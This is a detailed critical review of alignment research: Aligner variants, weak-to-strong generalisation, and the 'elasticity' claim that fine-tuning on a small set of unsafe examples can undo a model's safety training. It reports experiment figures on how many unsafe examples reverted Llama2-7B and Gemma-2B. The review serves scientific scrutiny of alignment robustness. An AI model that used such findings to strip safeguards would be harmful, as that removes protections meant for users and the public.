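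The maths results support this reasoning. An 8B Stream Aligner raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by about 3.5 points on 700 problems from the three easier levels of MATH. A 70B Stream Aligner raised it only slightly more, by 4.1 points after 20 rounds of correction. In a separate comparison on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Stream Aligner added 5.8 points, while DPO added 0.3 and SFT lowered accuracy by 0.5. Each problem has a known answer, so these results depend much less on the judge's preferences than the safety results do.

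The safety results are much weaker. The abstract reports that a 2B Stream Aligner made Llama2-70B-Chat 41.2 percent more helpful and 36.0 percent more harmless. Both figures come from round 7. The change in harmlessness was negative in six of the seven earlier rounds, including −32.7 percent in round 2 and −12.0 percent in round 6. The gain in helpfulness peaked at 76.1 percent in round 3 and had fallen to 9.9 percent by round 10.

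The researchers blame unstable evaluation methods for the swings. With 700 test questions, chance would usually move a score by only a few points, so a jump of 48 points in a single round suggests a fault in the judging or a much smaller sample. The comparison with the original Aligner is also unreliable. Aligner's scores of 21.3 and 7.2 are identical to Aligner-2B's results on HarmfulQA in the earlier paper, but Stream Aligner was tested on questions from the group's own safety datasets.

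The original Aligner took ten times as long as Stream Aligner to produce its first token and about 25 percent longer per token. But Stream Aligner has to edit a partly written answer and have the upstream model continue it, which not every paid service allows.

### A medical version

In *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios* (2025), Meng, Ji and colleagues trained a 2B Aligner on 267,524 anonymised medical records from 21 hospital departments. Physicians and data scientists marked responses as preferred or rejected according to clinical guidelines. The researchers then attached Med-Aligner to eight upstream models, including GPT-4 and two models built for medicine.

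Aligner raised helpfulness by an average of 41.3, 30.3 and 27.3 percent on three sets of medical questions. It raised harmlessness by 10.9 percent on BeaverTails and 16.6 percent on HarmfulQA. The median gain on TruthfulQA was 1.7 percent. GPT-4 gained only 0.1 percent on that test, which the researchers attribute to its already strong training.

Medicine is a sensible use for the design, since a small model trained on a hospital's records could add knowledge that a larger general chatbot lacks. However, the scores came from reward and cost models that, much like Med-Aligner, were trained on medical experts' preferences. These models may have rewarded answers that sounded like the training data, whether or not the medical advice was better. The harmlessness tests used general harmful questions, so they provide little evidence about wrong doses or missed diagnoses. Meng and colleagues acknowledge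 the lack of clinical trials and plan to run some.

They also cite top rankings on AlpacaEval as further validation, but success on simple general instructions is no evidence of medical skill.

### Can a small model still improve a much stronger one?

Aligner received early recognition, including an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The newsletter *'Aligner', Debate, and the Unknowable* introduced it as a new form of weak-to-strong generalisation. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed another method that works with any upstream model and can pursue several objectives at once. Aligner's code attracted less attention. By May 2025, Ji and colleagues' repository had 170 stars and eight forks (copies made by other developers), and it had last been updated in January.

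Researchers study weak-to-strong generalisation because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Aligner's 2B model corrects GPT-4, but it learned its corrections mostly from GPT-4 and human annotators, so the supervision was not weak. Stream Aligner's training data likewise came from GPT-4 and two other large models. These experiments show that a small model can learn to apply corrections from strong editors, but not that a weak supervisor can work out what a stronger system got wrong.

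Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyse two ways of training a strong model on a weak supervisor's answers. In weak training, the strong model learns from the answers directly. In label refinement, it improves the answers before learning from them. They prove that, under their assumptions, both methods leave errors that no amount of extra data can remove.

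Their mathematical model treats the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as a desirable and an undesirable persona. Alignment changes how often each concept appears. The weak answers indicate which concept the strong model should use, but imperfectly. The chance that a refined answer follows concept k is

q̂(k | x) = Σ q(k′ | x) × P(k | x, k′)

where x is the question, q(k′ | x) is how often concept k′ should appear, and P(k | x, k′) is the chance that the strong model infers k when the right concept is k′. The sum runs over every k′. If the desirable persona should always appear, but the strong model misreads the weak answers 20 percent of the time, a fifth of the refined answers will have the wrong persona. Collecting more questions doesn't change that fraction.

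In a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model, weak training reduced accuracy. Refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully teach the persona. A third method, which first identifies the separate concepts, avoided both problems, but Somerstep and colleagues consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

Label refinement is the reverse of Aligner because the strong model produces the final version, so the proof doesn't apply to Aligner's ordinary use. Weak training is closer to fine-tuning an upstream model on Aligner's corrections, and the result for weak training suggests that the upstream model may learn Aligner's mistakes along with its improvements.

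A simpler explanation for why Aligner's effect on accuracy fades as upstream models improve is that there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. Suppose Aligner fixes 20 percent of wrong answers and spoils 3 percent of right ones. If the upstream model is wrong 40 percent of the time, Aligner adds 8 points of accuracy and removes 1.8. If the model is wrong only 5 percent of the time, Aligner adds 1 point and removes almost 3. The remaining mistakes are also likely to be the hardest to spot, so the share that Aligner fixes should fall too. Meng and colleagues note that newer models' errors can be subtle enough to escape even experts.

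A small model can still usefully correct a much stronger one's answers when the correction depends on a rule or on information that the stronger model doesn't have. It could remove a forbidden kind of advice, add a required warning or apply a hospital's own guidelines. It is a poor choice for checking a proof or a long program, and a strong upstream model can probably do more by criticising its own work, as GPT-4 already did for helpfulness. The original Aligner was trained on texts capped at 2,048 tokens, and Ji and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work. Neither Aligner nor its two successors were tested on an upstream model newer than 2024, so it is unknown how often they would make a current model's answers worse.

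## What is the elasticity claim, and how is it derived?

Unlike Aligner, most alignment methods change the model itself, and the change is useful only if it survives later training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues argue that it often won't. A model learns from trillions of tokens in pretraining and far fewer in alignment training. They argue that further fine-tuning does much more damage to what the model learned from the smaller dataset, so the model drifts back toward its pretraining behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity.

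Elasticity has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, so training it away from that behaviour is harder than training it back. Rebound means that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster that training tends to come undone when someone fine-tunes the model in the opposite direction, for example on unsafe answers after safe ones.

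"Resist" here describes a statistical tendency, not an intention. The theory does not assume that the model has goals or knows it is being trained, and its central theorem would apply equally to a table of word frequencies.

### The formal definitions

Inverse alignment means undoing alignment training with little data. Take a model θ₀, train it on an alignment dataset D_a, and call the result θ₁. Then train θ₁ on a much smaller dataset, D_b, and call the result θ₀′. The second step is inverse alignment if

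ρ(θ₀′, θ₀) ≤ ε

where ρ measures how far apart two models are and ε can be any positive number, however small. If a developer trained a model on 10,000 safe answers and someone else restored its original behaviour with 200 unsafe ones, that would be inverse alignment.

Elasticity makes this possible. A model is elastic with respect to D_a if an "algorithmically simple" procedure, using some dataset D_b much smaller than D_a, can bring it back to within a fixed distance ε₀ of θ₀.

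These definitions are loose. They set no threshold for "much smaller" or "algorithmically simple", and with a large enough ε₀ almost any model would be elastic. They also require only one suitable D_b, which an attacker could design for the purpose. A model could therefore be elastic by definition and still keep its safety training through ordinary fine-tuning on recipes or legal documents. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that models tend to revert "upon further fine-tuning".

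Ji and colleagues set ρ to the compression rate, which is a dataset's length after the model compresses it, divided by its original length. The compression rate is an imperfect measure of distance because two models can compress a dataset equally well and still behave differently.

### Why predicting text is the same task as compressing it

A compressor saves space by giving common items short codes and rare items long ones. The ideal code for an item with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so an item with probability 1/2 needs one bit and an item with probability 1/8 needs three. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can do better on average.

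Suppose a language has 16 possible tokens. Storing each token without compression takes 4 bits, so a four-token sentence takes 16 bits. Suppose a model, reading from left to right, gives the sentence's four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The ideal code takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits, for a compression rate of 7/16, or 0.44. A worse model that gives each of these tokens half as much probability needs 2 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 11 bits, for a rate of 0.69. In practice, arithmetic coding comes very close to these lengths.

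The training loss for a language model is the same sum, with natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. A model that predicts a dataset better therefore also compresses it better, so Ji and colleagues can study compression rates instead of training losses.

### A model that knows only the top of a tree

Neural networks are hard to analyse directly, so Ji and colleagues replace the language model with an idealised compressor. They write every answer in a dataset as a string of 0s and 1s and arrange the strings in a tree. At each node the next step is 0, 1 or an end marker, and the path from the root to an end marker spells out one answer. The end marker's weight is that answer's probability, and every other node's weight is the sum of the weights directly below it.

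A finite model can't learn a tree of unlimited depth. Ji and colleagues assume that it learns the top d layers perfectly and that d grows with the model's size. The compressor discards everything below layer d and applies Huffman coding to what remains.

Huffman coding builds a code by repeatedly joining the two least likely items. With four answers of probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it first joins the last two into a group of 0.3, then joins that group to the other 0.3, and finally adds the 0.4. The resulting codes are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long and average 1.9 bits, just above the theoretical minimum of 1.85, called the entropy.

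The compressor cuts an answer longer than d tokens into segments and codes each separately. The expected code length is therefore the number of segments times the entropy of the pruned tree, with both rounded up. If d is 10 and the entropy is 6 bits, a 35-token answer has four segments and takes 24 bits.

Binary tokens are harmless, since any token can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. Assuming perfect top layers is a bigger problem. A full binary tree has about a trillion paths by layer 40, but 40 binary tokens carry less information than three tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. Real models handle long texts because they generalise between similar contexts instead of storing each path. They also use earlier text to predict what comes next, while this compressor starts afresh with every segment.

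### Putting the datasets together

The theorem concerns three datasets: the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂, and a small added dataset D₃ that stands for later fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues assume that the model learns one tree for all three, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

p(x) = (|D₁| p₁(x) + |D₂| p₂(x) + |D₃| p₃(x)) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Here x is an answer, pᵢ(x) is its probability in dataset i, and |Dᵢ| is the size of that dataset. Up to a constant factor, the compression rate for dataset i is

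γᵢ = −(1/d) Σ pᵢ(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over all the answers in the pruned tree. The answers come from one dataset but the code suits the pool, so a dataset that differs from the pool compresses badly.

A toy case with one harmful request and two possible answers, comply and refuse, illustrates this. Suppose 90 percent of the answers in the pretraining data comply, 90 percent of those in the alignment data refuse, and the pretraining data are nine times as large. In the pooled data, 82 percent of answers comply. Encoding a compliant answer then takes 0.29 bits and encoding a refusal takes 2.47, so the average answer takes 0.51 bits in the pretraining data and 2.26 in the alignment data.

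Ji and colleagues also normalise the rate by subtracting log M, where M is the number of end points in the pruned tree. If all M answers were equally likely, each would need a code of length log M, so the normalised rate measures how much better or worse the model does than a code that treats all answers alike. M stays fixed as the added dataset grows, so subtracting log M does not affect how fast the rate changes.

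### The elasticity theorem

Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, the size of the pretraining data relative to the alignment data, and let l = |D₃|/|D₂|, the relative size of the added data. The theorem assumes that k is very large and l very small. It states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(−k × dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl < 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0

where γ₁ and γ₂ are now the normalised rates for the pretraining and alignment data. The derivative dγ/dl is the speed at which a rate changes as the added dataset grows, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". A lower rate means better compression. According to the theorem, then, fine-tuning on a little added data makes the model slightly better at predicting its pretraining data, and worse at predicting its alignment data by about k times as much.

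Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 2 trillion tokens and aligns it on 100 million, so k is 20,000. Fine-tuning on another million tokens makes l equal to 0.01. For every unit the pretraining rate falls, the alignment rate rises by about 20,000 units. On this basis, Ji and colleagues state that fine-tuning undermines alignment more than pretraining "potentially by orders of magnitude".

In the toy case, k is 9. Adding a dataset a tenth the size of the alignment data, in which 90 percent of answers comply, lowers the pretraining rate by 0.0006 bits and raises the alignment rate by 0.0056 bits, a change about nine times as large.

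### The two springs

Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both springs, and each stretches by the force divided by its stiffness (Hooke's law). A 10-newton pull stretches a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre by 1 centimetre, and a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre by 10 centimetres.

In the analogy, a dataset's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in its compression rate corresponds to the spring's stretch. Size times change is the same for both datasets, just as stiffness times stretch is the same for both springs. The pretraining data are the stiff spring, which hardly stretches, and the alignment data are the soft one.

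The analogy works for the sizes of the changes but not for their directions. Both springs get longer under a pull, whereas in the theorem one rate falls and the other rises. A stretched spring also returns to its old length as soon as the pull stops, but an aligned model doesn't change until someone trains it again, and how it changes then depends on the new data.

### Where the factor of k comes from

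The factor of k needs none of the machinery of trees and Huffman codes. Before the added data arrive, the model fits the pretraining and alignment data together as well as it can. No small change can then shorten the total code for the two datasets, so any bits that a small change saves on one must be lost on the other. In symbols, at l = 0,

k × dγ₁/dl + dγ₂/dl = 0

Any gain on the pretraining data is spread over 20,000 times as many tokens as the loss on the other dataset, so it is 20,000 times smaller per token. This part of the argument is sound, and it also holds for a neural network if training has reached the best balance between the two datasets.

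The equation doesn't determine which dataset gains. If 90 percent of the added answers in the toy case refuse, the alignment rate falls by 0.049 bits and the pretraining rate rises by 0.006. The alignment rate still changes far more than the pretraining rate, but now it improves. A large k therefore means that later training can move the alignment rate a lot in either direction.

### Which way the rates move

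The theorem describes elasticity only if the normalised rates change in the right direction, and Ji and colleagues' December 2024 version is inconsistent about which direction is better. It defines the normalised rate as log M − γ but describes smaller values as better. If a code that treats all answers alike takes 10 bits and the model takes 7, the definition gives +3, and better compression makes the number larger. The appendix uses the definition and concludes that both normalised rates rise as the added data grow. This would mean that the model gets better at both datasets, which is impossible if it already fits them as well as it can.

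A later version defines the rate as γ − log M, which matches the description, and its two rates move in opposite directions. However, it also assumes that the three datasets are independent, so an answer's frequency in one is unrelated to its frequency in the others. Under that assumption, the directions are the reverse of those in the theorem.

The error comes from an approximation. Let Xᵢ be an answer's probability in dataset i divided by the average probability of an answer, so that its mean is 1. At l = 0, the speed at which the pretraining rate changes is

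dγ₁/dl = 1/(k + 1) − E[X₁X₃/(kX₁ + X₂)]

where E is the average over answers. The proof replaces kX₁ + X₂ with kX₁, because X₂ is small in comparison. The right side then becomes 1/(k + 1) − 1/k, or −1/(k(k + 1)), which is negative as the theorem requires. But this remainder is itself tiny, of order 1/k², and so is the part that the proof discards. The discarded part is positive and slightly larger. For the Pareto distribution that Ji and colleagues assume, it is about α²/(α² − 1) times as large, where α is the distribution's shape parameter. Once it is included, the pretraining rate rises, and the balance equation then requires the alignment rate to fall.

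This makes intuitive sense because unrelated data even out the model's probabilities. If half the added answers in the toy case comply and half refuse, the share of compliant answers in the pool falls slightly, the pretraining rate rises by 0.0025 bits, and the alignment rate falls by 0.022 bits.

The theorem's claimed directions do follow under a different assumption. On the paper's website, Peking University states the theorem for pretraining data with three equal parts, one distributed like the alignment data and another like the added data. Alignment training then gives one kind of text more than its original share, and the added data shift the balance back toward the original mixture.

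The repaired theorem applies to a narrower set of cases, such as a model that learned both polite and abusive text in pretraining, was then aligned on polite text, and was later fine-tuned on abusive text. It gives no reason to expect the same effect from fine-tuning on additional polite text, or on text unlike anything in pretraining.

### The Pareto assumption

Ji and colleagues assume that the relative probabilities Xᵢ follow a Pareto distribution, and they name this choice as the main limitation of the theory. The Pareto distribution is a standard description of quantities such as wealth, where a few cases are far above the average. Its probability density is αc^α/x^(α+1) for x above a minimum c, and zero below it. They use the same α and c for all the datasets.

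The derivation also assumes that α and c are "sufficiently large". But the average of X must be 1, which fixes c at (α − 1)/α, so c can never reach 1. With α = 3, c is 2/3, and no string in the pruned tree has less than two thirds of the average probability. With α = 10, the minimum is nine tenths of the average. Real text is very different, because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish that almost never occurs.

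The factor of k holds without the assumption, and the directions in which the rates change don't depend on the Pareto form either. If the datasets are independent and have the same distribution, whatever it is, the pretraining rate rises and the alignment rate falls whenever k is above 1, unless all answers are equally likely.

### Training in sequence

The most serious problem is that the theorem treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets at once. Developers train on them one after another, and the order matters a lot because neural networks tend to lose earlier skills when they train on something new (catastrophic forgetting). The theorem would give the same result even if the alignment data came first and the pretraining data last.

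Pooling can't even explain why alignment training works. In the toy case, the "aligned" model still complies with 82 percent of harmful requests because there is nine times as much pretraining data as alignment data. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 100 million of alignment data, alignment training would change almost nothing under pooling. It works in practice because it comes last, and because training on a small dataset can change a model much more than the dataset's share of all the text would suggest.

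The theorem also does not model the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model's parameters during training. It therefore leaves out the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and any penalty for moving far from the starting model, all of which affect how much a dataset changes a model.

For the same reason, the ratio of 20,000 doesn't imply a large change. A million added tokens make up one part in two million of a pool of 2 trillion, so adding them can reduce the pool's probability for any answer by at most that fraction. The effect on the alignment data may be 20,000 times the effect on the pretraining data, but both are far too small to notice.

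Completely undoing alignment in the toy model would take eight times as much data as the alignment dataset contained, even if every added answer complied. The model would then comply with 90 percent of requests, as it did before alignment. But the formal definition of elasticity requires a dataset much smaller than the alignment data. The theorem compares the speeds of two changes, so it doesn't show that such a small dataset can restore the model's earlier behavior.

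It is also unclear which value of k applies to a real model. Most pretraining text has little to do with how a chatbot should answer a harmful request. If the two kinds of data compete only where they suggest different answers to similar prompts, the relevant ratio may be far below 20,000.

### What follows for real fine-tuning

The balance argument is most useful when a developer trains on several datasets together, for example by mixing safety examples into a larger collection of general instructions. If the safety examples are a small part of the mixture, a slight shift towards the rest can make the model lose far more per token on the safety examples than it gains on the rest. Ji and colleagues suggest keeping the amounts of data for different alignment goals as similar as possible. They also propose calculating how much data a new goal needs if the model must keep meeting its earlier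 ones. They acknowledge that real datasets mix many features, which makes it hard to separate them into the independent distributions the theory requires.

The theorem concerns compression rates and doesn't give the rate of harmful responses. The compression rate for the alignment data can rise because the model has begun to comply with harmful requests, or because it still refuses them but would now word its refusals differently. The average number of bits doesn't distinguish between the two.

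The theorem also doesn't predict that larger models are more elastic. It represents model size only by the depth d, which cancels in the ratio of the two rates of change. More pretraining data increases k, but this raises the alignment data's sensitivity only relative to that of the pretraining data.

Rebound doesn't follow directly either, because it is a claim about what happens as alignment training increases, and more alignment data make k smaller. The toy case does show a weak form of rebound. With three times as much alignment data, the same added dataset of mostly compliant answers raises the alignment rate by 0.0068 bits instead of 0.0056, because compliant answers are now rarer in the pool and adding them changes it more. But the model also starts out better aligned, and it remains much better aligned than the one with less alignment data. Evidence that rebound is strong enough to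 leave the more heavily aligned model worse off has to come from experiments.

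## What did the elasticity experiments show?

Ji and colleagues tested elasticity on open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters. To look for resistance, they compared how easily a model could be trained toward later stages of its own fine-tuning and back toward earlier ones. To look for rebound, they fine-tuned models on good examples and then on bad ones. Nearly all the results went in the predicted direction, but several would look much the same if models had no tendency to keep or return to their pretrained behavior. The paper was published at ACL in July 2025, where it won a best paper award, and a later version adds several controls in its appendices.

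### Resistance: training forward and backward

The researchers trained a pretrained model with SFT for one epoch, or one pass through the examples. They split the examples into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each part, so checkpoint 1 had learned from a third of the data and checkpoint 3 from all of it. Each checkpoint then answered prompts held out of training, and its answers became a new training set.

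Forward alignment trains an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers. Inverse alignment does the reverse, which should move the later checkpoint back toward pretraining. If models resist alignment, inverse alignment should be easier, and Ji and colleagues took a lower training loss as evidence that it was easier.

The experiments used Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, with Alpaca's general instructions, TruthfulQA and the safe answers in BeaverTails as training data. In the table, 3→1 means that checkpoint 3 was trained on checkpoint 1's answers. The first three loss columns are for backward training and the last three are for forward training.

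| Data | Model | 2→1 | 3→2 | 3→1 | 1→2 | 2→3 | 1→3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama2-7B | 0.1589 | 0.1953 | 0.1666 | 0.2018 | 0.2143 | 0.2346 |
| Alpaca | Llama2-13B | 0.1772 | 0.2149 | 0.1835 | 0.1958 | 0.2408 | 0.2345 |
| Alpaca | Llama3-8B | 0.2540 | 0.2268 | 0.2341 | 0.2573 | 0.3229 | 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama2-7B | 0.1909 | 0.1719 | 0.2011 | 0.2069 | 0.1721 | 0.2542 |
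| TruthfulQA | Llama2-13B | 0.1704 | 0.1544 | 0.1825 | 0.1830 | 0.1640 | 0.2429 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama3-8B | 0.2118 | 0.2100 | 0.2393 | 0.2256 | 0.2173 | 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails | Llama2-7B | 0.2730 | 0.2654 | 0.2845 | 0.2809 | 0.2691 | 0.2883 |
| BeaverTails | Llama2-13B | 0.2419 | 0.2320 | 0.2464 | 0.2439 | 0.2327 | 0.2606 |
| BeaverTails | Llama3-8B | 0.2097 | 0.2008 | 0.2277 | 0.2156 | 0.2427 | 0.2709 |

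The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied widely. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, training checkpoint 3 on checkpoint 1's answers gave a loss of 0.1666, and the reverse gave 0.2346. If these are averages per token, as is usual, the model typically gave the right token a probability of 85 percent going backward and 79 percent going forward. For the same model on TruthfulQA, the losses between checkpoints 2 and 3 were nearly equal, at 0.1719 backward and 0.1721 forward.

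The median gap is about 8 percent of the forward loss. Eight gaps are below 3 percent, and six of those are on BeaverTails, so the evidence is weakest for safety training, which is the paper's main concern.

Ji and colleagues report one figure for each case and no spread over repeated runs, so the smallest gaps mean nothing individually. The overall direction is unlikely to be luck, though. The three comparisons in each row share checkpoints, so they aren't independent. But even counting each row only once, the chance of all nine favouring the backward direction would be 1 in 512 if both directions were equally likely.

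### Why backward training might be easier anyway

The two directions train on different answers, and some answers are harder to fit than others. A model's average loss on a large set of answers can't fall below their entropy, and a later checkpoint may write more varied answers than an earlier one. Suppose checkpoint 3's answers had an entropy of 0.20 and checkpoint 1's had 0.14. Forward training, which uses the later checkpoint's answers, would then tend to show the higher loss even if models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behavior. A simple control would be to subtract each checkpoint's loss on its own answers from the loss of the model trained on them, but Ji and colleagues don't report those losses.

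The table allows a partial check because checkpoints 1 and 3 both trained on checkpoint 2's answers. Checkpoint 3 had the lower loss in eight of the nine rows, all except Llama2-13B on Alpaca, so harder answers can't fully explain the results.

The distance between checkpoints might explain the rest. Fine-tuning often changes a model most at the beginning, so checkpoint 3 may resemble checkpoint 2 more closely than checkpoint 1 does. The other columns fit this explanation fairly well. When two checkpoints were trained on answers from checkpoint 1 or checkpoint 3, the one closer to the checkpoint that wrote the answers had the lower loss in 15 of 18 cases.

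In the later version, the researchers consider whether ordinary transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with a related one, could explain resistance. Checkpoint 2 has seen more of the SFT data than checkpoint 1, so transfer learning should make checkpoint 3's answers easier for it to learn. They argue that the Alpaca results contradict this prediction, but only the results for Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B do. The Alpaca results for Llama2-7B match it, as do the results for all three models on TruthfulQA and BeaverTails.

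In an appendix, Ji and colleagues repeat the experiment on Llama2-7B with more closely spaced checkpoints and use KL divergence instead of the training loss. KL divergence is a better measure in principle because it is zero when two models match, however varied their answers are. Between checkpoints 1 and 2 it was 0.4568 forward and 0.2796 backward, and between checkpoints 2 and 3 it was 0.3778 and 0.2752. However, they describe these figures as a "change" in divergence, which could mean either the distance left after training or the distance covered. The smaller backward figures support resistance only if they measure the distance left.

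None of these comparisons includes the pretrained model. Checkpoint 1 had already been trained on a third of the SFT data, and on TruthfulQA each later checkpoint was trained on fewer than 300 more questions than the one before. The experiment shows an asymmetry over a short stretch of fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure how hard it was to move the model away from pretraining.

### Rebound: good examples, then bad ones

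The rebound experiment more closely resembles an attempt to remove a model's safety training. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 good examples, then on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 bad ones.

In one version, the good examples were positive film reviews from IMDb and the bad ones were negative reviews. The researchers gave each model the first two to eight tokens of a review and let it write the rest. A sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, then labelled the completed reviews, and each model's score was the share labelled positive.

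The other version used safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails. The researchers scored each new answer with the cost model from Safe RLHF and averaged the scores. This average can worsen because many answers became slightly less safe or because a few became much less safe, so it doesn't measure the rate of harmful answers.

On both tasks, models with more good training started with better scores but lost them faster. Scores fell steeply after a small number of bad examples, then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep fall to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained behaviour, and the levelling off to resistance, because by then the model is close to that behaviour. They also report that the curves cross, so the models with the most good training end up with the worst scores.

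The steep fall needs no special explanation, because a model that starts higher has further to fall. For example, if two models write positive reviews 90 and 70 percent of the time, and every 100 negative reviews halve the distance to a floor of 20 percent, the first 100 lower the first model by 35 points, to 55 percent, and the second by 25, to 45 percent. The flattening is also ordinary, because each additional example usually changes a model less than the one before, and the share of positive reviews can't go below zero.

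Heavy training on good examples can speed up the fall in another way. In SFT, the push on the target token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave that token. If a model has learned to give a negative word a probability of 1 percent, the push is 0.99, compared with 0.5 at 50 percent. Bad examples therefore produce larger early corrections in a model that has become very confident in good ones, regardless of its starting point.

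A higher starting point can't explain why the curves cross, because in the invented example the first model stays ahead however many negative reviews follow.

Skills shared between the two training stages could explain this result. A model trained on 10,000 positive reviews has learned to be positive, but it has also learned to write film reviews, a skill it can reuse when it is trained on negative ones. A model trained on 1,000 may still be learning what a review looks like. Similarly, 10,000 safe answers give a pretrained model a lot of practice at answering questions, which unsafe answers also require. Ji and colleagues could have tested this explanation by giving every model 10,000 reviews in the first stage and varying only the share that was positive, but they report no such test.

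### A pull from pretraining or a push from the new data

In all the group's rebound experiments, the second dataset directly opposes the first. Unsafe examples would make a model less safe whether or not it tended to return to its pretrained behaviour. The clearest way to separate this tendency from the effect of the examples would be to follow safety training with neutral data, such as recipes. The tendency should then make the model less safe even though nothing in the new data encourages unsafe behaviour.

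Ji and colleagues reversed the order, training three sizes of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, on negative reviews first and positive ones second. Models with more negative training had worse scores at the start of the positive training and better scores at the end. Rebound is therefore not peculiar to positive reviews. But either the new data or a return toward pretraining could explain the result, because in both orders the model moves toward whatever it saw last.

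In a stronger control, the researchers measured the return to pretraining directly. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on safe answers and measured the KL divergence between each model and its pretrained version. They then trained each model on unsafe answers until the divergence fell below 0.01, and recorded how many unsafe answers that took.

| Safe examples | Llama2-7B: divergence after safe training | Llama2-7B: unsafe examples to return | Gemma-2B: divergence after safe training | Gemma-2B: unsafe examples to return |
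|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 | 0.18 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 | 0.21 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 | 0.24 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 | 0.25 | 598 |

The paper's best evidence for rebound is that models with more safe training needed fewer unsafe examples to return to their pretrained versions, even though they had moved further from them. The greater distance alone would predict that they needed more. Shared skills don't easily explain the result either, because a model that kept its new skill at answering questions should have stayed some distance from the pretrained one.

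The formal definition of elasticity requires that a much smaller dataset can undo the training. This wasn't the case with 1,000 safe examples, which took almost as many unsafe ones to undo. The requirement was met with 10,000 safe examples, which took about a fourteenth as many unsafe ones to undo for Llama2-7B and a seventeenth as many for Gemma-2B. Part of this change comes from diminishing returns in the safe training, because ten times as many safe examples increased the divergence by only 29 percent for Llama2-7B and 39 percent for Gemma-2B.

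Two details would make the result easier to interpret. Ji and colleagues don't specify which prompts they used to measure the divergence, and a model can match its pretrained version on some prompts while differing on others. They also stopped the unsafe training once the divergence fell below 0.01. If the divergence had stayed that low with more training, that would suggest a pull toward pretraining, whereas a rise would mean the model had only briefly resembled its pretrained version while becoming less safe than it had ever been.

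In another appendix, the researchers replaced SFT in the second stage with one of four preference methods (RLHF, DPO, KTO or SimPO). They first trained Llama2-7B on positive reviews through SFT, then applied each method with negative reviews as the preferred texts and, where the method uses pairs, positive reviews as the rejected ones. With all four methods, scores fell faster in models that had received more training on positive reviews.

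The experiment shows that several methods can undo SFT, which was the first stage every time. It doesn't test whether alignment achieved through RLHF or DPO, which are common in the final stages of a chatbot's training, can be undone in the same way. Peking University's project page therefore goes too far when it cites the experiment as evidence that the phenomenon persists across alignment methods.

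### Larger models and more pretraining

Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters to see whether rebound grows with model size. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later, on both film reviews and safety. In an appendix, they report the same pattern for film reviews when DPO replaces SFT in the second stage.

Larger models often learn more from the same number of examples, so they may gain more from the good data and then respond faster to the bad. The researchers describe a stronger response "to both positive and negative data". To show that larger models return to pretraining more readily, the researchers would have to compare models that started with equal scores, or divide each fall by the earlier gain, and the published curves don't do either. Each curve is an average over the different amounts of good training.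 The shading shows the spread across those amounts, not how much the results would vary between repeated runs.

To test the effect of the amount of pretraining data, Ji and colleagues used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They compared the checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. The more data a checkpoint had been trained on, the faster its performance fell at first and the more slowly it fell later, which they consider consistent with their theorem.

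The experiment matches the theorem less closely than it appears to. The theorem is about the size of the dataset, but TinyLlama's developers reached 3 trillion tokens by going through roughly 1 trillion tokens of text about three times. Between the first and last of these checkpoints, the model mostly trained on text it had already seen. A later checkpoint has also had more training and may learn new material faster for that reason.

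The later version adds checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens. At 0.1 trillion, additional negative reviews barely changed the share of positive output. By 0.5 trillion the effect was clear, so Ji and colleagues say it begins between those two checkpoints.

Dataset size doesn't easily explain this result. If a review averages 300 tokens, 10,000 reviews contain 3 million tokens, and 0.1 trillion tokens of pretraining data are about 33,000 times as much. That ratio is easily large enough for the theorem to apply, yet the effect was almost absent. A simpler explanation is that a model this early in pretraining can't write reviews well enough to learn their tone from a few thousand examples. Rebound would then depend more on how capable pretraining has made the model, and less on the ratio of the two datasets.

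### How far the results reach

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost prevented them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment. They also lacked the closely spaced pretraining checkpoints needed to find when elasticity appears. They state in the abstract that elasticity increases with model size, but they list a quantitative analysis of whether it does as future work. The evidence on size comes from three sizes of one model family, so the more cautious wording fits it better.

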